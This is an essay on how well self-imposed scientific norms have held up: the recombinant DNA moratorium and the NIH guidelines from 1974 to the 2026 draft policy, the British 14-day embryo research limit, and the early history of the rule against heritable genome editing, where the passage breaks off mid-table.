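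The result was a letter in *Science* in July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Berg and colleagues asked scientists only to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria. They admitted that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that the pause might mean abandoning some worthwhile experiments.

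Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. This is good evidence that a professional norm can restrain people, because no law or funder required them to stop and the field was very competitive. However, the claim that everyone complied is hard to verify, since nobody inspected the laboratories. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because few laboratories could do the experiments, the leaders of several had signed the letter, and the signatories had promised a meeting early the next year to decide what to do.

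In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on the methods of two of the signatories, Cohen and Boyer. The application broke no promise, but Stanford officials worried about how it would look to claim ownership of the technique while advising other scientists to go slowly.

### Asilomar and the first guidelines

In February 1975, about 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. David Baltimore, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), opened the meeting by excluding the genetic engineering of people and military uses from discussion. The organisers had considered inviting his MIT colleague Ethan Signer, who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the technology, but did not. This left the narrower problem of how to do the experiments without letting a dangerous organism escape.

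The participants decided, though not unanimously, that research could resume under strict conditions. Scientists would match the containment of each experiment to its estimated risk. The organisers published these conclusions that June as the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975).

The agreement weakened quickly. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Donald Fredrickson recalls that by spring 1976 the voluntary agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". He was director of NIH at the time, so he was well placed to know. But he gives no examples of scientists who broke the agreement. He also had a reason to stress the urgency, because he was explaining why he had issued guidelines before finishing the environmental review the law required.

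NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment for the laboratory and a level of biological containment for the organism. One such organism was K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had used for decades.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard practice for handling microbes |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating aerosols |
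| P3 | The whole laboratory kept at lower air pressure than its surroundings |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | The ordinary K-12 strain, which is unlikely to colonise the human bowel |
| EK2 | K-12 weakened so that about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety scientists have checked by feeding it to animals |

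If someone spilled a billion EK2 bacteria down a sink, about ten would be expected to survive. The drafters considered no containment level safe enough for some experiments and prohibited them, including certain transfers of drug resistance and the deliberate release of organisms containing recombinant DNA.

The guidelines bound only research that NIH supported, and NIH could enforce them by withholding its money. This was a powerful sanction in 1976, because NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects. Other federal agencies soon applied the same rules to the research they funded. But the guidelines were not law, so a company using its own money could ignore them.

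Local committees, later called institutional biosafety committees (IBCs), had little to decide at first. Fredrickson explains that scientists preferred to deal with NIH's central office because they did not want local colleagues second-guessing their experiments. They soon regretted this, since the office had to approve every change to a project and was slow.

### Cambridge and Congress

On the evening that NIH announced its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT. The city then set up a review board of citizens and threatened a complete ban if the board could not agree on acceptable rules. According to Aidinoff and Kaiser, the board met in public twice a week throughout the autumn, with scientists explaining their plans to people outside the field and critics debating rival safety measures. In February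 1977 the city council unanimously adopted an ordinance based on the board's work. The ordinance went beyond NIH's guidelines by creating a five-person biohazards committee and requiring regular inspections.

Cambridge passed an ordinance, and *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, Judith Johnson's 1982 briefing for Congress, reports that several states and local governments had adopted rules by then. The National Library of Medicine's account is therefore wrong that none of the federal, state or local proposals for legal controls became law. Local laws matter because a city can regulate everyone within its limits, whoever pays for the research. Cambridge's ordinance gave clear rules to the biotechnology companies that soon spun off from the city's universities. The city became a centre of the industry, so the extra rules evidently did not drive companies away, although Harvard and MIT would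 have attracted many of them anyway.

A committee of federal agencies told the health secretary in May 1977 that only a federal statute could extend the guidelines to all American research. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978. Some would have required licences for researchers and laboratories, and at least one would have stopped all the research until somebody had assessed the risk. NIH invited leading scientists to read passages from the proposed laws, including the heavy penalties. The scientists and their societies then lobbied hard against the bills. Two got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. A milder bill in 1980 would only have required people not covered by the guidelines to report their work to the government, and Congress did not act on it.

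British physiologists had lobbied just as intensely against the Cruelty to Animals Act a century earlier. They weakened it but could not stop it, so every experimenter in Britain came under the same law. The American biologists were more successful, so private laboratories never came under a federal rule like the one the biologists themselves had to follow.

### How NIH loosened the rules

Within six months of issuing the guidelines, Fredrickson thought they clearly needed revision. But NIH had included no procedure for changing them, and it took two more years of hearings, lawsuits and environmental reviews to produce a new version, after which changes came quickly.

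| Revision | Main changes |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Many experiments exempt; less containment for others, especially those using K-12; a public procedure for future changes |
| January 1980 | Less physical containment for some K-12 experiments; many scientists using K-12 need to notify only their IBC |
| November 1980 | Containment reduced for more organisms; notification simplified again |
| July 1981 | Research using K-12 and a few other hosts exempt |
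| April 1982 | Guidelines rewritten but still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding; certain experiments still need prior review by NIH or an IBC |

The K-12 exemption of July 1981 was the largest change in coverage. Johnson reports that about 80% of recombinant DNA studies used K-12 as the host, the organism that receives the new DNA. By that estimate, the guidelines' coverage of NIH-funded studies fell from 100% to about 20% within a month, even if every scientist kept obeying the rules. Exemptions for other hosts would lower the 20% figure, and exceptions to the K-12 exemption would raise it.

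The invented Society of Dream Recorders also ended up with 20% coverage, but only because outsiders had bought headbands. Here the committee in charge of the rule deliberately exempted people who were still under its control. Coverage also depends on how the norm is stated. If the norm is that scientists should follow NIH's detailed containment rules, coverage collapsed in 1981. But a scientist using a harmless strain with ordinary laboratory hygiene was still following the norm that containment should match the risk. This broader norm is closer to what the scientists agreed at Asilomar, but its survival is only reassuring if K-12 really was harmless.

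### Erosion or learning

Most of the evidence available at the time suggested that it was. Fredrickson admits that the molecular biologists who drafted the first guidelines had not consulted enough experts on infectious disease, who could have told them how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic pathogen. In June 1977 specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review old and new data on bacterial hosts. Further meetings on viruses and plant diseases led to more changes before the 1978 revision.

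Basic biology also made some of the original fears less plausible. Scientists discovered that introns, stretches of DNA that do not code for protein, interrupt many animal genes. Animal cells remove introns when they read a gene, but bacteria cannot, so a bacterium that picked up a fragment of animal DNA was less likely to make anything from it. Yi says this discovery contributed to NIH's decision to relax the rules in late 1978.

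The people who judged this evidence had an interest in the outcome. At a public hearing in 1976, Roy Curtiss, a prominent scientist in the field, pointed out that researchers who helped write the guidelines might seem to have a stake in them. Yi thinks growing political support for deregulation and private ownership in genetic engineering contributed to the loosening. The 1981 exemption began with a letter from representatives of the IBCs, which would have fewer experiments to review as a result. But these representatives had probably seen more real proposals than anyone else.

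NIH loosened the rules most for the strain that scientists knew best. If commercial pressure had been the main cause, the rules should have loosened for every organism, whatever the evidence about it. A 1981 proposal is a better test, because it would have relaxed the obligation itself.

That April, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, both biologists, asked NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) to turn the guidelines into a voluntary code. Their plan would have reduced containment for most experiments and abolished all penalties, but kept the list of prohibited experiments. Baltimore was an insider who had signed the 1974 letter and helped organise Asilomar. A working group met twice that summer and opposed making the rules voluntary. After several redrafts, its chair, Susan Gottesman, proposed a version that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The RAC approved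 it in February 1982 by 17 votes to 3.

Data on K-12 could justify less containment for K-12, but not an end to rules for work with more dangerous organisms. The committee seems to have recognised this difference, which is the best evidence that it was learning rather than letting its standards drift. Non-scientists did not decide the vote. Six of the members who joined in December 1978 were not biologists, but even if all six were still serving and voted with the majority, the majority would have won 11 to 3 without them.

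The committee relied too much on a treaty in another decision. In June 1982 it considered prohibiting the use of recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, but decided not to because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already banned such weapons. Yousif Shamoo, a biologist at Rice University, points out in the university's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* that some states were later found to have been violating the convention. A prohibition in NIH's guidelines would not have stopped them, but the committee had treated the treaty's wording as evidence that the problem was solved.

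### Breaches, penalties and private companies

The best-documented early breach happened at UCSF in January 1977, while several laboratories were racing to clone the insulin gene. Axel Ullrich, a junior researcher, cloned the rat version using the plasmid pBR322. Yi reports that Ullrich mistakenly believed NIH had certified it. His colleagues learned of the breach on 4 February but kept studying the bacteria and confirmed that one colony contained insulin DNA. They eventually destroyed the bacteria. The university investigated only after rumours spread, and its report to NIH is dated January 1978.

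The team then published a similar result using a plasmid that NIH had certified. Some people suspected that the experiment had not happened as described, because the team finished it only three weeks after the certification. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory that year wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". This was one laboratory in an unusually intense race, so it is poor evidence about the whole field. But Boyer had signed the letter calling for the moratorium less than three years earlier, and his junior colleagues had apparently not adopted its caution.

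Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, committed a more serious breach in 1980. He put recombinant DNA into the bone marrow cells of two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, without approval from his university's review committee. Cline lost NIH grants and gave up a senior post. NIH could punish him for conduct abroad because he depended on its money at home, but it could not have done the same to a privately funded scientist.

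Most companies chose to follow the guidelines, according to Johnson. Nobody can check how well they followed them, because companies had no duty to report their experiments. A 1980 bill that would have created one failed. Companies also had reasons other than conscience to comply. Congress might still have legislated, as cities such as Cambridge already had. The health secretary had encouraged regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use their existing powers to extend the guidelines to private research. Cohen said Stanford would require companies that licensed its patent to obey the guidelines, though Yi doubts the patent did much to control how people used the technique. One obstacle to compliance was that companies had to disclose their plans to the RAC, and NIH had limited power to protect trade secrets.

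Boyer's company, Genentech, found a way around the rules. Cloning the human insulin gene from human DNA required a P4 laboratory, and Boyer did not want to work in one. In February 1977 he contacted chemists at a hospital near Los Angeles who could build an artificial insulin gene from its chemical components. The guidelines addressed unknown fragments of natural DNA, so they did not apply to an artificial gene. Genentech and its partners used this approach to make another human hormone in bacteria in 1977 and insulin in 1978.

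Genentech had avoided the rule by removing much of the danger, so it would be unfair to call this simple evasion. Scientists had worried that natural animal DNA might contain a hidden tumour virus, which a gene built piece by piece could not. But the episode also revealed a weakness in rules that define their scope by technique, since another technique may produce the same organism. NIH has since added "or synthetic" to the guidelines' title.

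### Gene therapy, gene drives and outdoor release

The Asilomar scientists had set aside the engineering of people, but the RAC later began reviewing human gene therapy, which treats disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells. For years it could examine individual trials in public. NIH (2019) ended that role and stopped requiring researchers to send it their trial plans and reports of harmful side effects. It argued that the FDA already collected this information and that the evidence no longer justified treating gene therapy differently from other medical research. The committee got a new name and a broader job, advising on emerging biotechnology.

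Some of the 43 responses to the proposal objected that nothing could replace the RAC's public discussions, particularly as new gene-editing methods were arriving. Others said that local committees lacked expertise and had relied on the RAC's advice. NIH replied that IBCs had always been responsible for the biosafety of these trials and would continue to review them. Patients and local communities lost a national forum, but the basic requirement for independent review survived. Unlike the RAC's rules, the FDA's have the force of law and bind private companies.

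Containment rules are harder to apply to gene drives. A parent with one copy of a gene normally passes it to about half its offspring. A gene drive increases that share, so the gene can spread through a wild population over several generations. In 1976 scientists weakened K-12 so that almost none of the bacteria would survive an escape, but an escaped animal with a gene drive might pass the change on to a whole species.

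NIH (2024) kept gene-drive research within the guidelines and added requirements, which took effect in September 2024. Scientists must use at least the second of four biosafety levels, which are the modern equivalent of P1 to P4. The institution must appoint a biological safety officer, and its IBC must have access to someone who can judge the ecological effects of an escape. NIH thus strengthened the old norm for a technique that nobody at Asilomar had planned for. But the new requirements cover only contained research. NIH said it did not fund the release of gene-drive organisms, and it made no rules for such releases.

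Deliberate release has otherwise become ordinary. The 1976 guidelines' ban ended long ago, and Rice University reports that farmers now use engineered or other nitrogen-fixing bacteria on millions of acres of American land. Other agencies, such as the Department of Agriculture, regulate some outdoor uses. The principle of matching precautions to risk could apply outdoors too, but airlocks and weakened bacteria don't help when the organism has to survive in a field to work. At a 2025 meeting marking Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, some scientists proposed environmental safety levels for outdoor use.

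### The draft policy of August 2026

On 19 August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the guidelines. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would regulate laboratory research based on whether it involves a biohazard (something that could harm human health) rather than recombinant DNA. Under the existing guidelines, a scientist does not need an IBC's approval to grow an unmodified disease-causing virus, but may need it to add a gene to a much safer virus.

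| Research | Existing guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| A university with NIH funding grows an unmodified virus that causes human disease | Not covered | Covered |
| The same university keeps gene-drive mosquitoes in a laboratory | Covered | Covered |
| The same university studies genetically modified tomatoes | Covered, though some work needs only notification | Not covered |
| Somebody releases gene-drive mosquitoes outdoors | Not covered | Not covered |
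| A company without NIH funding modifies a dangerous virus | Not covered | Not covered, but NIH encourages it to comply |

Some institutions had already made the main change themselves. NIH noted in 2019 that many IBCs reviewed all research on pathogens, whether or not it involved recombinant DNA. These committees did more than NIH required, which is better evidence of a working professional norm than compliance with a grant condition.

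The draft would sort research into tiers. NIH and an IBC would both have to approve work on new or poorly understood agents. An IBC would review most other work with significant risks, and could let one member or a small group approve simpler experiments. These include work with genetically modified organisms from the lowest-risk group, to which K-12 belongs. Scientists using K-12 might therefore need approval again, 45 years after NIH exempted them, unless their work posed no potential risk to human health and so fell outside the policy.

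The draft would also require institutions to be more open. Since June 2025 they have had to publish the minutes of IBC meetings. They would now also have to publish accident reports, which people can currently get through freedom of information requests (NIH 2026, table of changes). IBCs would have to tell NIH about the most serious incidents within 24 hours or as soon as the institution learned of them. A new national centre would collect confidential reports of near misses, and NIH would not use these to punish anyone if the incident caused no infection or release into the environment.

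An institution that takes any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all its relevant research, including projects funded by others, and could lose its grants if it did not. A laboratory with no NIH money could still decline to follow the policy, as it could in 1976. Biosafety Now, a campaign group, asked for rules that had the force of law and applied to everyone, according to NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026), but the draft does neither. NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026) records that microbiologists disagreed about plant research. Some thought it was outside an IBC's proper job, while others warned that dropping it would leave a gap where the Department of Agriculture did not require a permit.

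Comments closed on 19 October 2026. NIH did not appear to have issued a final policy by early December, so the existing guidelines remained in force. The new rules would take effect six months after NIH published the final version, in mid-2027 at the earliest.

The government has imposed its own moratorium, whereas in 1974 the scientists doing the experiments chose which ones to stop. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page describes a separate federal policy that prohibits "dangerous gain-of-function research", roughly, experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful. Work that NIH has identified as potentially in this category is paused until NIH decides how to apply the policy.

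### The dispute over Asilomar

Berg later said that recombinant DNA might owe much of its success to scientists' early caution. The National Library of Medicine, which reports his view, describes the episode as the scientific community regulating itself. It says that the pause slowed research only briefly, and that shared rules then helped scientists work safely and eased public fears.

Aidinoff and Kaiser think this story leaves out most of the people who made the rules work. They see the biologists' self-policing as only a small part of the process, and think people in places like Cambridge came to trust the research because citizens had questioned the scientists and written their own conditions for it. Fredrickson's recollections support them on one point, which is that he issued the guidelines when he did partly because local critics were threatening to regulate or ban the research. But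 he also thought the scientists' honourable start had provoked a dangerous overreaction, and he was glad that Congress had not passed a law.

Berg's view holds up well for the first year and a half. Scientists stopped when their colleagues asked them to and resumed under conditions that many found irritating. After that, self-government is harder to separate from outside pressure, because NIH could withhold grants and cities could pass ordinances. Neither side can prove that its preferred form of oversight protected the public, since the danger from most of these experiments turned out to be small.

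Other critics object to what the scientists chose to discuss. Yi lists J. Benjamin Hurlbut, writing in 2015, among those who consider Asilomar too technocratic because it reduced a moral and political question to one of laboratory safety. Baltimore's opening remarks are good evidence for this criticism. A defender could answer that 150 people would never have agreed about eugenics, weapons and patents in four days, and that containment was the most urgent problem. That seems to justify the meeting's agenda, but the meeting is not evidence that scientists can settle the larger questions, because they did not try to.

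The anniversary meeting in 2025 took on many of the subjects that the first one had excluded. Participants spent three months drafting 27 separate appeals rather than one agreed statement, and each appeal needed the support of only 10% of attendees. One case they discussed was Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes. Its developers had left the DNA of viruses known to infect people out of the training data. Within a month of the model's publication, a user had trained it on the missing data and posted the result online.

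## The 14-day limit on growing human embryos

The recombinant DNA guidelines restricted experiments that scientists were already doing. In 1984, a British committee proposed that scientists should not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, which nobody could yet do. Parliament made this limit law in 1990, but no laboratory came close to it until 2016. Only the years since then provide much evidence about whether the norm survives when scientists are able to break it.

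### Why the committee wanted a line that people could count

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in 1978. IVF produced embryos outside the body, where scientists could also experiment on them. In 1982 the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a 16-member committee on IVF and related techniques. The government released many of the committee's papers in January 2016, and *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) uses them to reconstruct how the committee chose the 14-day limit.

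When the members met in November 1983 to discuss embryo research, they knew that eight of the letters received so far supported IVF and 284 objected to experiments on embryos. Most members wanted to allow some research, but they recognised that the public would not accept it without a firm stopping point. Franklin and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Discussions concerning the statutory time limit for maintaining human embryos in culture* (2017) describe the several stopping points the members could choose from.

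| Days after fertilisation | Stage of development | Who raised it, or why |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | The embryo starts to implant in the womb | On the committee's list of options |
| 11–12 | Implantation ends | On the committee's list of options |
| 14 | The primitive streak starts to form | The committee's choice |
| 17 | Early neural development begins | The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists thought it might be suitable |
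| 20 | Not stated | The Home Office's chief inspector suggested it |
| 22–23 | The central nervous system begins to form | People mainly concerned about pain might put the limit a few days earlier |

The primitive streak is a line of cells that appears on the embryonic disc, the small group of cells from which the fetus develops. Most of the embryo's other cells become the placenta and membranes. One streak normally means one fetus and two streaks mean identical twins, so until the streak appears nobody can say how many individuals the embryo will become. Anne McLaren, the committee's leading biologist, explained this to the other members, and Jenny Croft, the committee's secretary, later recalled that her explanation persuaded most of them.

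An advisory board to the US health department had already proposed a 14-day limit in 1979, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), and some members of Warnock's committee thought that scientists widely considered it reasonable.

The committee's report described embryo development as continuous, with no single stage at which research obviously has to stop, and did not claim that an embryo acquires moral importance on day 14. But it said that the law needed a precise limit "in order to allay public anxiety". Warnock told Franklin and a colleague in 2008 that a biological stage would not have been enough by itself. Another scientist could have argued that a different stage mattered more, or that a particular embryo was developing late. A limit in days is much harder to dispute because, as Warnock put it in a remark reported in BioEdge's *Another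 call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records".

Seven of the 16 members still dissented, some because they opposed all embryo research and others because they opposed creating embryos for research.

### The Act of 1990 and its spread abroad

Britain had only voluntary regulation of embryo research until 1990, when Parliament had to choose between banning the research completely and allowing it within limits. Scientists had a strong reason to support the 14-day limit, because the likely alternative was a ban. The limit also did not restrict their work at the time, because embryos survived in the laboratory for at most five to nine days, depending on the account. *Should we extend the 14 day period for cultivating human embryos*, from the British fertility and genetics charity PET, calls the limit "distinctly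 theoretical" in those years.

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* prohibits anyone from keeping or using an embryo after the primitive streak appears. It treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14 at the latest, counting the day the embryo's creation begins as day 1 and excluding any time in storage. An embryo created at noon on 1 June therefore reaches the limit at the end of 14 June, when it is thirteen and a half days old, or sooner if the streak appears before then.

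The Act also set up a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses each research project. The HFEA can refuse a project even if it stays within the 14-day limit. It cannot let researchers grow embryos for longer than 14 days, however valuable the results might be, because only Parliament can change the limit.

Other countries also adopted the 14-day limit, some in law and others in guidelines. Cavaliere (2017), in *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, counts over a dozen with a statutory limit. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14 day embryo research limit extension* lists the United States, Japan, China and the Netherlands among the countries that follow the rule. For about three decades, no scientist in these countries had to give up an experiment to comply.

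### The experiments of 2016

In 2016, teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University in New York reported a way of growing human embryos for much longer than before. Cavaliere says the embryos survived for about 13 days after fertilisation, while a background paper in the Nuffield Council's 2017 collection says both teams kept at least one embryo to the 14-day mark. The figures may differ partly because of how days are counted, since an embryo that is 13 days old is in its fourteenth day under the British Act.

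Both teams then destroyed the embryos. Continuing would have been a crime in Cambridge, so the British team's decision shows only that the law worked. The Rockefeller team stopped to comply with national guidelines, which is better evidence that the norm itself restrained people. That evidence is limited, because nobody knows how much longer the embryos would have lived, and because a team that ignored the guidelines would have had to admit it to publish the results.

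The limit now prevents research that could be valuable. Scientists can study embryos up to day 14, and from about day 28 they can sometimes get tissue from miscarriages and terminations. They know much less about the two weeks in between, when the first organs start to form. Studying embryos from this period might help to explain miscarriages, heart defects and spina bifida. In a June 2026 briefing, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics said that embryos could now survive beyond 14 days, and that researchers were destroying them at that point because the law required it.

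### The proposals to allow 28 days

The Nuffield Council held a workshop in December 2016 and found no clear case for changing the law. Researchers had barely begun to study days seven to 14 of development, and nobody had explained in detail what they would learn from embryos older than that. Warnock also thought it was too soon to extend the limit. According to PET's *The Warnock Report and the 14 day rule*, she wanted to give the public time to understand the new research, and feared that asking for a longer limit would provoke a backlash from opponents of embryo research.

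By 2018, Appleby and Bredenoord were already discussing a 28-day limit in *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?* In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines influence laboratories in many countries, removed growing embryos past 14 days from its list of prohibited research and provided for case-by-case review instead. The guidelines cannot override national law, so the change did not affect what scientists could do in Britain, but it removed the fixed limit in any country that relied on the guidelines.

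The Health Council of the Netherlands later recommended raising the Dutch limit to 28 days (Bristows' *Human embryo research should we re draw the line*). The HFEA recommended the same limit for Britain in November 2024, and its chief executive, Peter Thompson, announced it at PET's annual conference (BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). The HFEA said in its statement that the research would be strictly regulated and for purposes already set out in the law. Presumably each project would still need its own licence, and 28 days would be the most the HFEA could allow.

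Supporters also argue that a longer limit would make better use of scarce embryos. IVF patients in Britain donated about 17,000 embryos to research in 2004 but only 675 in 2019. The decline may be partly because scientists can now make some kinds of stem cell without embryos. The 14-day limit only sets a deadline for destroying donated embryos, so it does not save any of them.

The public seems fairly open to a change. In a 2017 YouGov poll of 1,740 people, 48% supported an extension to 28 days, 19% wanted to keep the existing limit, 10% wanted to ban embryo research and 23% did not know. In a longer public discussion in 2023, participants were generally willing to consider a modest extension but worried about how far later extensions might go.

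The Nuffield Council is reviewing the rule again. It first promised a final report for mid-2026, but by April 2026 it had postponed publication to the autumn and planned to release the results of its public dialogue on the same day (Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5* (2026)). The report does not appear to have come out by early December. The council's *Public dialogue* page, updated on 3 December, still presents the future of the rule as an open question. The council says it will set out options for the government and will not campaign for any of them.

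According to a 2025 comment in *Nature*, excerpted in Briefly's *Human embryo research*, the government had announced no plan to change the law after the HFEA's recommendation. There is no sign that it has announced one since.

### Embryo models made from stem cells

Scientists can also grow human stem cells into structures that imitate parts of early development. These stem cell-based embryo models might help researchers study infertility, miscarriage and the safety of medicines in pregnancy. In Britain they fall outside the regulations on embryos, so the 14-day limit does not apply to them.

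A limit measured in days is also hard to apply to an embryo model. The limit was easy to enforce for embryos because everyone agreed to start counting at fertilisation, but models are made without fertilising an egg, so people may not agree on when to start. A model might take more or less than two weeks in a dish to resemble a two-week-old embryo. The primitive streak might not be a reliable signal either, if scientists can build a model that develops later features without forming a streak.

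Britain has adapted the rule to a new technique before. The original Act counted the 14 days from the day the egg and sperm were mixed, a starting point that cloned embryos lack because cloning does not use sperm. The courts nevertheless interpreted the Act to cover cloned embryos, and the amended Act now counts from when "the process of creating the embryo" begins. Parliament also allowed ministers to add new kinds of entity to the legal definition of an embryo through regulations, subject to its approval.

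The Nuffield Council advises against using this approach for embryo models because it thinks treating them as embryos would be disproportionate. It points to Australia, where a legal interpretation of this kind has effectively halted the research. Instead, it wants Parliament to state that models are legally distinct from embryos, ban anyone from implanting them in a person or animal for reproduction, and let regulators test flexible forms of oversight. Meanwhile, British researchers have a voluntary code of practice, which PET and Cambridge Reproduction, a research network at the University of Cambridge, published in 2024.

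The code may work well while a small number of specialists make the models and want to keep the public's trust. But, as with the voluntary rules for recombinant DNA, nobody can force outsiders to follow it. Models could also reduce how much research the 14-day rule covers, without anyone breaking it, if scientists use them for work that would once have required embryos. They are unlikely to replace embryos completely, though. Scientists have to compare a model with a real embryo to check its accuracy, so better models may even increase the demand for embryos older than 14 days.

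### Whether the limit was ever a moral one

David Jones, a Catholic bioethicist, argues in the Nuffield Council's 2017 collection that the 14-day limit was never really a rule. He compares it to a speed limit set higher than any car can go. In his view, it reassured the public by prohibiting something impossible, while letting scientists use as many younger embryos as they liked. He argues that if Parliament raises the limit soon after scientists reach it, that will prove it never expressed a moral belief.

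The timing partly supports this argument. An embryo on its fifteenth day is the same now as it was in 1984, and most of the pressure to raise the limit came after the limit began to restrict research. Few moral traditions draw the line at 14 days. Many Christians think that embryos deserve protection from conception, while Jewish and many Islamic authorities give particular importance to day 40 or later. Warnock had no personal objection to experiments on embryos at any stage, according to a private note by Croft, but accepted that the public needed a limit.

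Jones is less convincing if he means that the committee set out to make an empty promise. Before the November 1983 meeting, a briefing paper warned members that such limits were often based on how long embryos could survive, and that a technical breakthrough could overturn this reasoning. Croft later made the same point, saying that if the committee had justified 14 days by what was feasible, it would have had no defence once "some clever person" kept an embryo alive for 21. The members looked for a biological reason so that the limit would still make sense when somebody could break it. According to PET, they expected that to become possible much sooner than it did.

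Supporters of extending the limit say that it was a compromise and can be renegotiated. Parliament kept the power to change it. Some describe the rule as a fence where society stops to decide whether to go further, and Franklin argues that laws of this kind last because legislators can alter them. If Parliament originally weighed the embryo's value against the benefits of research, larger benefits are a legitimate reason to weigh them again.

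But extending the limit to 28 days would mean abandoning some of the original reasons for it. The argument about twins supports a limit at about 14 days, not 28. The argument about pain could allow a later limit, but the nervous system starts to form at 22 or 23 days, and the committee's cautious version of the argument would stop research a few days before that. The *Nature* comment suggests that neurons and sensations arise only after the period that researchers want to study. If that is right, Parliament would be acting on better knowledge, much as the NIH did when it relaxed its rules for a bacterium that turned out to be harmless. If the only new fact is that embryos now survive longer, Parliament would be changing the limit only because the technology had improved.

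Jones also objects that the case for studying later embryos has no limit, because scientists could use it to justify research at eight, 16 or 24 weeks. Supporters of a 28-day limit can reply that the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes at about that point and gives researchers a visible sign to stop. Researchers also have less need to grow embryos after that, because they can use tissue from lost or terminated pregnancies. However, this tissue is hard to get, and if it stays scarce, scientists could ask for a longer limit again.

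So far the limit has lasted longer under pressure than Jones's argument suggests. Ten years after the Cambridge experiment, the British limit is unchanged, even though the regulator and many scientists want to raise it. Inertia probably explains some of this, since changing the limit takes an Act of Parliament and a government willing to reopen a bitter debate. The international society needed only to revise its own guidelines, and it dropped the fixed limit within five years.

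## The rule against making gene-edited babies

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that a resulting child can pass the change on. In countries that allow embryo research, scientists may edit the genes of a human embryo and study it for up to 14 days. Under a separate norm, nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. One scientist broke this norm in 2018, and several companies have since said they want to make heritable editing safe enough to use.

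### The norm before CRISPR

Most gene therapies alter somatic cells, such as blood or liver cells, whose DNA a patient's children do not inherit. American regulators treated heritable changes differently early on. In 1985 the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee announced that it would not "at present" consider proposals to alter eggs, sperm or embryos. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Neither rule prevented private clinics from doing such work with their own money.

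The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty on human rights and medicine, was stricter. Article 13 allows doctors to modify a person's genome only if they do not aim to change the genome of any descendants. This ban has no expiry date, and the article lists no conditions for lifting it. But it binds only the countries that ratified the treaty, and Britain and Germany never signed.

Scientists gave up little by following these rules, because nobody could edit an embryo's genes accurately. But fertility doctors came close to breaking them in 1997, when a clinic in New Jersey began injecting fluid from donors' eggs into patients' eggs. A few of the children carried some of the donor's mitochondrial DNA, which girls can pass on to their own children. The FDA intervened only in 2001, so the profession had evidently not agreed on whether the norm covered this technique.

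### What CRISPR made cheap

Older editing tools needed a specially designed protein for each gene. CRISPR, which biologists turned into an editing tool in 2012, uses the same protein every time and a short piece of RNA to guide it to the right place. Heidi Ledford reported in *Nature* in 2015 that one of the older tools cost $5,000 or more to order, while the materials for a CRISPR experiment could cost as little as $30.

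Making a baby still required eggs from donors or patients, an IVF clinic and a willing couple, none of which had become much easier to get. CRISPR therefore took control away from the few laboratories that could design editing proteins, but not from fertility clinics. In April 2015 Junjiu Huang and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University in China reported the first use of CRISPR on human embryos. They chose embryos that could not develop into babies.

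### From "do not" to "not until"

Rumours about Huang's work were already circulating when two groups of scientists published warnings in March 2015. Edward Lanphier, who chaired a trade association for makers of gene and cell therapies, led one group. The other included David Baltimore and Paul Berg, who had organised the Asilomar conference forty years earlier. Three international summits followed, in Washington, Hong Kong and London. The US National Academies published a report between the first two summits, and an international commission set up by American academies and Britain's Royal Society published another in 2020.

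| Date | Source | Position on starting a pregnancy | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Lanphier's group | Scientists should agree not to do it | A compelling medical case, then open discussion |
| March 2015 | Baltimore and Berg's group | Strongly discouraged, even where legal | Discussion of the social and ethical implications |
| December 2015 | First summit | Irresponsible | Safety and efficacy resolved, and broad social consensus on the proposed use |
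| February 2017 | US National Academies | Trials might be permitted | A serious disease, no reasonable alternative, strict oversight and long-term follow-up |
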